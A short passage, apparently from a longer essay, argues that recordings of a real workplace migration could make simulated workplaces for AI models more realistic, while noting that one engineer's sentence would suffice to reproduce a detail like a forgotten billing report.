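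Recordings could also make simulated workplaces more realistic. A developer who wants models to play the finance department needs to know how long real finance departments take to reply, what they forget to mention, and how they react to bad news. A recording of the migration contains all of this, and the engineers would leave much of it out of their own account because they wouldn't think it worth writing down. A developer wouldn't need a recording to learn about the forgotten billing report, because one sentence from any of the three engineers would be enough to add a report like it to every simulated company.
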